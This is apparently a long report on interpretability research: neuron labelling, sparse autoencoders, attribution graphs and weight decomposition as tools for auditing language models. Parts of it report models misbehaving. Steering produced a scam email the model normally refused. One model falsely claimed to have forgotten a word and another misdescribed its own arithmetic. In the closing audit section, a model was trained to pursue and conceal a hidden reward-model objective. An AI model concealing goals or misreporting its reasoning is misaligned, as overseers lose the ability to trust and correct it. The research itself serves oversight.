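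Two comparisons would make the result more useful to testers. A script could try the same task using simple weight statistics, to check whether training leaves an obvious mark in the middle layer. Another language model could write its explanation from a fixed number of trial runs, without seeing any weights. If this second model did as well at the same cost, reading the weights would add little to ordinary testing. Repeating the test with deeper and wider networks would show how quickly any advantage disappears as networks grow.

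## Labelling the neurons of GPT-2 XL and the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Before language models could read raw weights, OpenAI tried using one to read activations. In 2018, Sellam and colleagues had built a program that quickly scored units against hypotheses, but a person still had to think of the hypotheses. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to propose hypotheses. The team wanted a written label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

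### A label for every neuron

The procedure has three steps, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* illustrates with a neuron that seemed to respond to films and entertainment:

1. Explain: GPT-4 sees passages of text together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 uses the label to predict how active such a neuron would be on each token of a text.
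3. Score: a program compares the predicted activations with the real ones.

The third step tests each label by using it to make predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people, and the method did worse on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels, and when researchers trained the network with a different activation function.

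A label can score well without describing what the neuron does next, because the score only measures how well the label predicts activations. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates at full stops. It might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" predicts the activations equally well in both cases. Such a label may also fail on unusual text.

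*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL labels more strictly, checking whether each neuron activates on all the texts its label describes and no others, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the labelled concept. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect their labels implied.

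A better explainer might have helped, but OpenAI also suspected that the neurons themselves were part of the problem. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several, often unrelated concepts (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*), so no short label can be right for them.

### Three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, and two units are enough to show how it works. Suppose a model has to keep track of three learned features, "mentions a bridge", "is in French" and "contains a code error". It can give each feature a direction in the plane of the two activations, with the directions 120 degrees apart. (These units have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.)

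| what the text contains | unit 1 | unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| code error | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| bridge and French | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

A later layer can recover a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's direction, adding the products and applying a ReLU. For a French text, the sum for "French" is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or 1. The sums for "bridge" and "code error" are both −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The model can recover any feature perfectly when it occurs alone. If two features occur together, the model recovers each at half strength, and if all three do, they cancel out. Storing features this way works only if they rarely occur together, which is true of most specific topics. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, so the features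 interfere much less.

A tester who looks at one unit at a time will never find these features. Unit 1 has the same activation for French and for a code error. Ablating single units doesn't help either. Setting unit 2 to zero leaves "bridge" intact but makes French texts and code errors indistinguishable, so the tester might conclude that unit 2 distinguishes French from faulty code. That describes the ablation accurately, but the model has no such concept. It represents the features as combinations of units, and somebody has to find the right combinations.

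### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

If most texts contain only one of the three features, their activations lie along three lines from the origin, and a program can find the lines without knowing what they stand for. The standard tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two layers:

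encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

decoder: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, eᵢ contains the weights that detect it, dᵢ is its direction, and b and c are biases. Training adjusts all of these to minimize, on average over many tokens,

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations x̂ are from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

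The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more entries than units can rebuild the same activations in many ways. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so strengths of (0, 1, 0) and (5, 6, 5) both rebuild a French text exactly. The first has a penalty of λ and the second of 16λ, so training favours the first, which is also the one a person can read. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every f, double every d and reduce the penalty without changing the output. This is the same rescaling that gives two ReLU networks different weights and identical behaviour.

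The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strength of features. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the strength the autoencoder assigns. This is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.95 if λ is 0.1. The underestimate is known as shrinkage, and Anthropic's researchers believe that it seriously harms the method.

### Up to 34 million features from one layer

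Researchers had shown by 2023 that sparse autoencoders produce readable features from small language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released that March and whose size it kept secret. They worked on one layer halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and recorded the running state that each layer reads and adds to. They trained three dictionaries:

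| features in the dictionary | inactive features | features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A feature counted as inactive if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Nearly two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were inactive and therefore wasted, although the researchers expected better training could reduce this share. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

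The features were much easier to label than neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, labelled the features, as GPT-4 had labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Its labels predicted the activations of 100 random features significantly better than those of 100 random neurons. Most of the features could not have been found by looking at neurons one at a time, because 82 per cent of those checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

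One feature shows how much testing a label may need. It became active at a misspelt variable name in a Python program, so it might have represented typing errors, or only errors in Python. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. They labelled it "errors in code", and suspect that other features represent other kinds of error.

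These checks mostly measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The concept was usually present when activation was high, but weak activations were often only loosely related to it. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble establishing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. A tester who wants to use a feature to detect deception needs to know this, because otherwise an inactive "deception" feature is poor evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone.

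### Steering the model with a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested whether features affect behaviour by fixing some of them at artificial values while the model ran, which they call steering. The values below are multiples of the highest activation each feature reached naturally.

| feature | value | what the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | described itself as the bridge |
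| errors in code | 3 | invented an error message for correct code |
| errors in code | −5 | gave the output that faulty code would have had without its fault |
| addition | 5 | claimed that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| scam emails | 10 | wrote a fraudulent email that it normally refuses to write |
| internal conflict | 2 | admitted that it could not forget a word, after normally claiming to have done so |

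The steering results fit the labels, which the researchers had chosen from the texts that activated the features, not from the effects of steering. But steering set features to values they never take in ordinary use, such as ten times their natural maximum, or negative values, which the ReLU rules out. The tests therefore show what a direction can do to the model, but are weaker evidence about what it does at normal strength. Removing features at their natural strength is a more careful test, and researchers use it to trace how features combine into an answer.

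### What a complete set would cost

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Templeton and colleagues found that, for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was likely to have a feature for a concept if the concept appeared in the training text at least roughly once per N tokens, where N is the number of working features, meaning those that are not inactive. With 12 million working features, a concept needs to appear about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working features.

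Information can be present even when no single feature represents it. The researchers point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This is only partly reassuring for a tester, since a search for a feature labelled "New York City" would still find nothing.

We can roughly estimate the computation needed to train a larger dictionary from two of their observations. Computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and the amount of data probably has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Ten times as many features would then take about a hundred times as much computation. Going from 12 million working features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much for a single layer.

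Templeton and colleagues don't know how many features there are or how they would tell that they had found them all, so they give no total. They think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short. They say that finding all the features in all the layers with their method would take much more computation than training Claude. They call this untenable and ask for more efficient methods.

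### The part that the dictionary leaves out

The three dictionaries each leave up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained. There is evidence that this remainder matters and is not just noise. Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Wes Gurnee, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, which found that replacing a model's activations with ones rebuilt from a dictionary changed its predictions more than random errors of the same size did.

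Larger dictionaries might help, but Templeton and colleagues had no independent standard for judging whether one dictionary was better than another. Over the range they tested, the training loss fell steadily and predictably as they used more computation. But this loss combines reconstruction error and sparsity, and they describe it as only a stand-in for their goal of finding features that explain the model.

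Not every expected feature turns up in a small network, either. In another report they cite, Robert Aizi used sparse autoencoders to look for 180 features describing the board in a network trained to play Othello, and found 9.

### Dictionaries that disagree

A dictionary's contents also depend on its size. The smallest Claude dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each more specific. This is called feature splitting. Some of the growth is real discovery, since the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. But some may come from the training objective.

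Suppose a model stores "French" as (1, 0) and "bridge" as (0, 1), so that a French text about a bridge gives (1, 1). A dictionary with these two entries rebuilds this activation exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. A third entry, "French text about a bridge", with the direction (0.71, 0.71), could rebuild it alone at a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. If such texts are common and the dictionary has room, training will favour the combined entry, even if the model always handles language and topic separately. The entry would still get an excellent label and pass a specificity test. Templeton and colleagues name messy splitting as a possible source of illusions, though they had seen no evidence that it had misled them.

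Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values between training runs. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the resulting dictionaries shared only about 30 per cent of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of what the model uses.

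Researchers could also read this result more favourably. If a model has far more features than the dictionary can hold, each run may find a different selection of real ones. The number of distinct features should then level off as researchers combine more runs. If the number keeps growing at the same rate, the extra features are more likely to be products of the method.

### When a simple probe does better

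The most damaging practical evidence against sparse autoencoders came from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team had been among their main developers. In March 2025 the team reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a model's activations. It compared classifiers built from a few dictionary features with linear probes, each of which is a single direction fitted to examples labelled "harmful" and "harmless". Both methods worked on requests similar to the training examples, but the probes did clearly better on new kinds of request. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

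Defenders reply that a probe detects only what its maker thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues had not expected a feature for internal conflict to matter when Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. They found it by looking at which features were active. They also built simple probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find certain features. None of these probes was interpretable, and most failed to steer the model. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's later result, because DeepMind's probes had many labelled examples rather than a handful.

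Researchers studying a network trained on Othello first assumed that it represents whether a square holds a black or a white piece. It actually represents whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. Templeton and colleagues say that dictionary learning would have avoided this mistake. That is true, but the method found only 9 of 180 board features, so it could easily have missed the right ones too. For a tester, a probe is better for detecting a known danger with plenty of labelled examples, while a dictionary is more useful for noticing something nobody had thought to label.

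DeepMind continued to work on the method, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. This is much broader coverage than the Claude study, which covered one layer of one model, and anyone can check it. But each dictionary may still miss features in its layer, and the objections about splitting and disagreement still apply.

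### Representations that a model can put into words

A newer approach avoids training a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change in the running state at one layer would alter what the model says, both immediately and later in the text. They measured this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results:

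J = average of ∂(state at the last layer) / ∂(state at this layer)

J is a table of gradients averaged over many contexts. Multiplying it by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and that token is the direction's label. The averaging matters because a change might raise the score of "spider" in one context by accident. A direction that raises it across many contexts is more likely to represent the word itself.

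The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the text. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations, the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time.

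Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for whatever a few of these directions can reconstruct. Typically about 25 directions are active above chance at once, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. To measure the effect of this small part, the researchers split a concept's representation into a J-space part and the rest, then separately swapped each part for the corresponding part of another concept's representation.

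| test | share of variance in the J-space part | success with the J-space part | success with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| changing which item the model names | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| changing the hidden step in a question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the second test, the success rate for the rest fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also held the relevant J-space values fixed, so most of the rest's effect must have passed through the J-space at later layers.

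In these two tests, a part with only about 6 to 15 per cent of the variance had most of the effect, so the percentage of variance in a missing part is a poor guide to its importance. An autoencoder that explains 95 per cent of the variance could still leave out the part that determines the answer.

Much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model now gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another test, the model had to break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking their length. It did this correctly even though the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model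 to report the length or reason about it.

Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token had similarly uneven effects. Removing them across the widest range of layers cut accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and judgements of grammar. Claude's summaries and translations became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, so Anthropic's summary is generous in saying that Claude still interacted normally without its J-space.

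Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with sparse autoencoder features. Only a small fraction of features point in J-space directions, and the others mostly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping. A tester interested in a model's reasoning might therefore start with the J-space and ignore most of a dictionary's features. But automatic behaviour could bypass the J-space, as the line breaks do, and the researchers accept that well-practised misbehaviour might too.

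The lens also has directions only for single tokens, while many concepts take several. In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly unreadable, which could mean that those layers hold nothing that can be put into words or that the lens can't find it. Since a vocabulary has more tokens than the running state has dimensions, a given state can be divided among them in more than one way, and the researchers have to choose a sparse combination, much as an autoencoder does. Anthropic ran all the main experiments on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic has also used the lens in safety audits of its models.

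### What "every feature" can mean

GPT-2 XL has exactly 307,200 neurons, but the number of learned features in a model depends on the method used to find them. "Every feature" could mean every entry in a particular dictionary, which is a finite list that a machine can label and search. A different dictionary size, sparsity penalty or random start would have produced a different list. "Every feature" could also mean every direction of the Jacobian lens, a list that is fixed by the vocabulary and leaves out whatever the model does without words.

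Even without finding the one correct list of features, a tester can make the narrower claim that the named features are enough to reproduce a certain behaviour, to within a stated error, on a stated range of inputs. To check this, the tester replaces the activations with those rebuilt from the named features and sees whether the behaviour stays the same. The tester can also remove the named features and keep only the remainder. If the behaviour survives, the model has another way of producing it, and the list is missing something important.

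The dictionary of three features for two units passes the first check on texts with one feature each, but on a French text about a bridge it rebuilds the activations at only half their true size. Whether it appears complete therefore depends on which texts are tested, and a set without any that combine features would not reveal the problem.

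## Tracing single answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of features lets a tester see which concepts are active on a text, but not how they combine into an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on how they combine. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace one answer through a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

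### A more readable substitute

In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token. Because the neurons in MLP layers respond to many unrelated things, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the layers' outputs using features that are easier to interpret. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features represent steps in a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives.

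Each feature reads the model's running state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

activations at layer n: aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙ · xₙ)

predicted MLP output at layer n: ŷₙ = D₁ₙ·a₁ + D₂ₙ·a₂ + … + Dₙₙ·aₙ

Here xₙ is the running state, E and D contain trained weights, and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises errors and the use of many features at once.

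The links across layers make the result easier to follow. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But if the original model strengthens the idea step by step, the shorter version misrepresents how it works.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. Putting a transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. (The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80 per cent confidence.)

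A replacement model that matches the original half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They measure the difference between each predicted MLP output and the real one, then add it back as a constant, called an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

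This exactness proves little, as the nine-parameter XOR network shows. Suppose a replacement contains only h1. On (1, 1) it outputs 2, while the real network outputs 0, so adding an error term of −2 makes the replacement exact. But that −2 is the whole contribution of h2, the unit that detects that both inputs are on, and the replacement does not explain it. Adding the same −2 on (1, 0) gives 1 − 2 = −1, when the right answer is 1.

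### From a prompt to a graph

Once attention and the error terms are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, which an attribution graph displays. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. Each edge has the value

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t,

where the weight covers every direct route from s to t through the running state and the fixed attention patterns. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The edges into a feature add up to the value it compares with its threshold.

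A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the less important ones. It first converts each edge into a share of the total input to the node it enters. Suppose an output receives 75 per cent of its input from feature A, and A receives 20 per cent of its input from an error term. The error term's influence on the output through A is then 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. A node's total influence is the sum of these products over all paths from it to the output. The program keeps the nodes that together account for roughly 80 per cent of the total influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

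The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

So far the graph describes only the replacement model. To test whether it also holds for the original model, the researchers changed a group of features there, often by reversing their sign, and checked whether later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. This test is limited because a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from fixed weights, so the experiment is almost bound to confirm it. Only effects further along can contradict the graph. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

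Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way. The resulting changes were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

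When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows two main kinds of path working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 57 lead to a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a "6 + 9" feature, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and any estimate within 4 of 95 would give the same answer.

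The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A single feature can't be active for every pair with a given sum and no others, for the same reason that a single unit can't compute XOR. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's value is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the threshold is zero and the feature is active for both pairs that sum to 5, it must also be active for at least one of the other two. The model therefore needs an intermediate step.

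Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of some features:

| reversed features | result |
|---|---|
| first number ends in 6 | answers 98 |
| second number ends in 9 | answers 91 |
| "6 + 9" | spreads its answers over a range of about 5 |
| "the sum is 95" | spreads its answers more widely |

The tests show that disturbing the last-digit path leaves the size estimate mostly intact, and vice versa. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact answers. The first answer, 98, has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, but the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second test, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91.

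When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human-written explanations, but learned to add by a different process, through training. A tester who asked the model about its method would get a correct description of the method taught in schools, which is not the one the model uses.

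The same "6 + 9" feature is active in texts that contain no sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. The citation is stronger evidence about the feature than another addition problem would be, because nobody would have chosen journal citations to test arithmetic.

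The Clock, a method of adding by rotation, may also describe the same computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how language models represent numbers and found patterns consistent with the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of that method.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that share is hard to quantify precisely, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. Even in those cases, the findings explain only a small part of what happens inside the model.

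A trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, but validation takes additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At one hour each, analyzing all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 would take one person about five working years.

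Training the transcoder takes additional computation. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres. A company can afford that, and the trained transcoder can be reused for every later graph, so human time is the tighter limit. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making the graphs on small open models. Researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

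Some of the failures come from the error terms. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a problem for testers, since unusual inputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

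Attention causes another failure. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly answers "B", for 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the text after "(B)" as correct, but it omits the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The researchers say that such gaps make many of their graphs "essentially useless".

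The graphs also leave out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why it invents facts about somebody, a researcher has to find these features among tens of millions of other inactive ones and work out why they were inactive. Comparing a prompt that names a known person with one that names an unknown person helps, but only someone who already suspects the cause will make that comparison.

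### From one prompt to every prompt

A correct graph for 36 + 59 may not hold for 47 + 28, because the error terms and attention patterns are specific to one prompt and a different set of features may be active on the next. The features can differ even when the model gives the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the features even more specific.

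Covering every input would require connections that don't depend on the prompt. A transcoder's weights provide these in principle, because the direct connection between two features through the running state is the same for every prompt. But millions of features share that state, so nearly all of them are connected, including many that are never active together. In the 18-layer model, the researchers examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

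One remedy is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. But this hides suppression. If feature A always prevents feature B from becoming active, the two are never active together, so an important connection looks unused.

It also helps to restrict the range of inputs. For two-digit addition, the researchers could draw a general map in which most connections made sense, with features for each number leading to table entries and then to sums. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. With addition, researchers can also plot each feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs. When Ameisen and colleagues relied on example texts alone, they mislabelled even these features, once labelling a "6 + 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". They expect labels for less clear-cut subjects, such as harmful requests, to be worse.

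To extend such a map to a whole model, researchers would need features that leave little in the error terms, an account of attention, and a way to separate real connections from accidental ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe the North Star of their field as a map with "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They say their own graphs fall short because they hold only locally.

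### Taking the weights apart

Another group of researchers thinks the substitute is the problem, so they divide up the original weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes a model's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them.

Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. The four first-layer weights of the XOR network are all 1, so they form a single part, which reads x1 + x2 and sends the sum equally to both units. This agrees with the better explanation of that network, in which everything depends on the sum.

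A matrix can be split in endless ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. The parts should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter on any one input, and each should be simple. The most demanding condition is that the output must stay nearly unchanged when any combination of the parts that don't matter is removed. If two parts contribute +5 and −5 on some input, removing either one alone shifts the output by 5, so they both matter even though removing them together changes nothing.

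The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), needed too much memory for large networks because each of its parts was as big as the whole model. The version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used less memory and tested removing random combinations of parts. When there are many parts, random tests can easily miss the few combinations whose removal does harm.

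Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for the most harmful combinations instead, and train the parts to withstand them. They decomposed a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 Small covered only one layer. They report that their parts are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, split less into narrow variants, and give a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts.

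The method also works on attention, which is treated as given in the Anthropic graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a function often spans several attention heads. For example, two parts together detect "it" combined with a form of "to be". They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the intended effect. Editing weights this way is a good test of an explanation, though they call theirs a proof of concept. The comparisons come from the team that built the method, and the model is less than a twentieth the size of GPT-2 XL. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that calling the parts a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

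### Models with most weights at zero

OpenAI tried making the model itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each unit had few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about as well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

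A model with fewer connections predicts text worse than an ordinary model of the same size, and OpenAI had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed was about that size, and commercial models are far larger.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have a meaning individually, far more than in ordinary models, including Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The zeros need no explanation, so a person could come closer to reading these models weight by weight than any other language model in this report. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one kind of text may be incomplete.

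A tester usually has to examine an existing model that nobody trained to be readable. OpenAI suggests training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. The sparse model would then be another substitute, and as with the transcoder, a tester would have to check that it works the same way as the original.

### Whether full understanding should remain the aim

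Researchers disagree about whether this work should aim for a complete account of a model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites a May 2025 commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott whose title calls mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest". Anthropic's results partly support that view. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was massive complexity, even behind simple answers, and that a faithful description apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph. If so, a complete account might be too large for anyone to use.

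Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic defend open-ended inspection, though they don't claim that it is close to complete. Like the defenders of sparse autoencoders, they value it for revealing things that nobody thought to look for. They set out to show that Haiku writes rhyming verse without planning ahead. But after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, and when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended that line with "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, but that was enough to overturn their expectation. On Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, where partial knowledge has proved useful without a complete account of any organism.

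The case for completeness is that partial explanations may not together explain the whole model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who divide a model into the wrong parts can describe each part correctly and still learn nothing about the model's overall behaviour. It calls for explanations that cover as much of the model as possible and whose parts combine into the whole. Bushnaq and colleagues add that without an account of the actual weights, it is hard to edit a model precisely or predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

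The two sides disagree less than the word "misguided" suggests. Gauderis and colleagues accept that explanations are partial in practice, and that their faithfulness depends on the inputs and on how much error a user will tolerate. Whether tracing single answers is enough also depends on what a tester wants to claim. One traced answer can reveal a fault, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no fault is only modest evidence of safety, because their method could easily have missed one. To claim that a model never does something, a tester has to account for every relevant input, and so far researchers have come close to that only in narrow areas such as two-digit addition.

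## Internal inspection in safety audits of large language models

Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method could easily miss a fault in a language model, but their case studies can't show how often this happens. To measure this, researchers plant a fault and give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. Nusrat and Nusrat did this with clinical networks, where a written protocol determined every right answer. A language model has no such protocol, and a planted behaviour may appear only in conversations about one subject.

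### A hidden objective and four teams

Much of a language model's training relies on a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's answers. If the reward model overrates answers with long lists, for example, the language model may learn to write lists even when they don't help. In a well-known auditing exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, then trained it to conceal this objective.

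*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting active features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that produced the feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. But the exercise also included other techniques, so its result doesn't show that features alone would have been enough. With only four teams, the detection rate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent.

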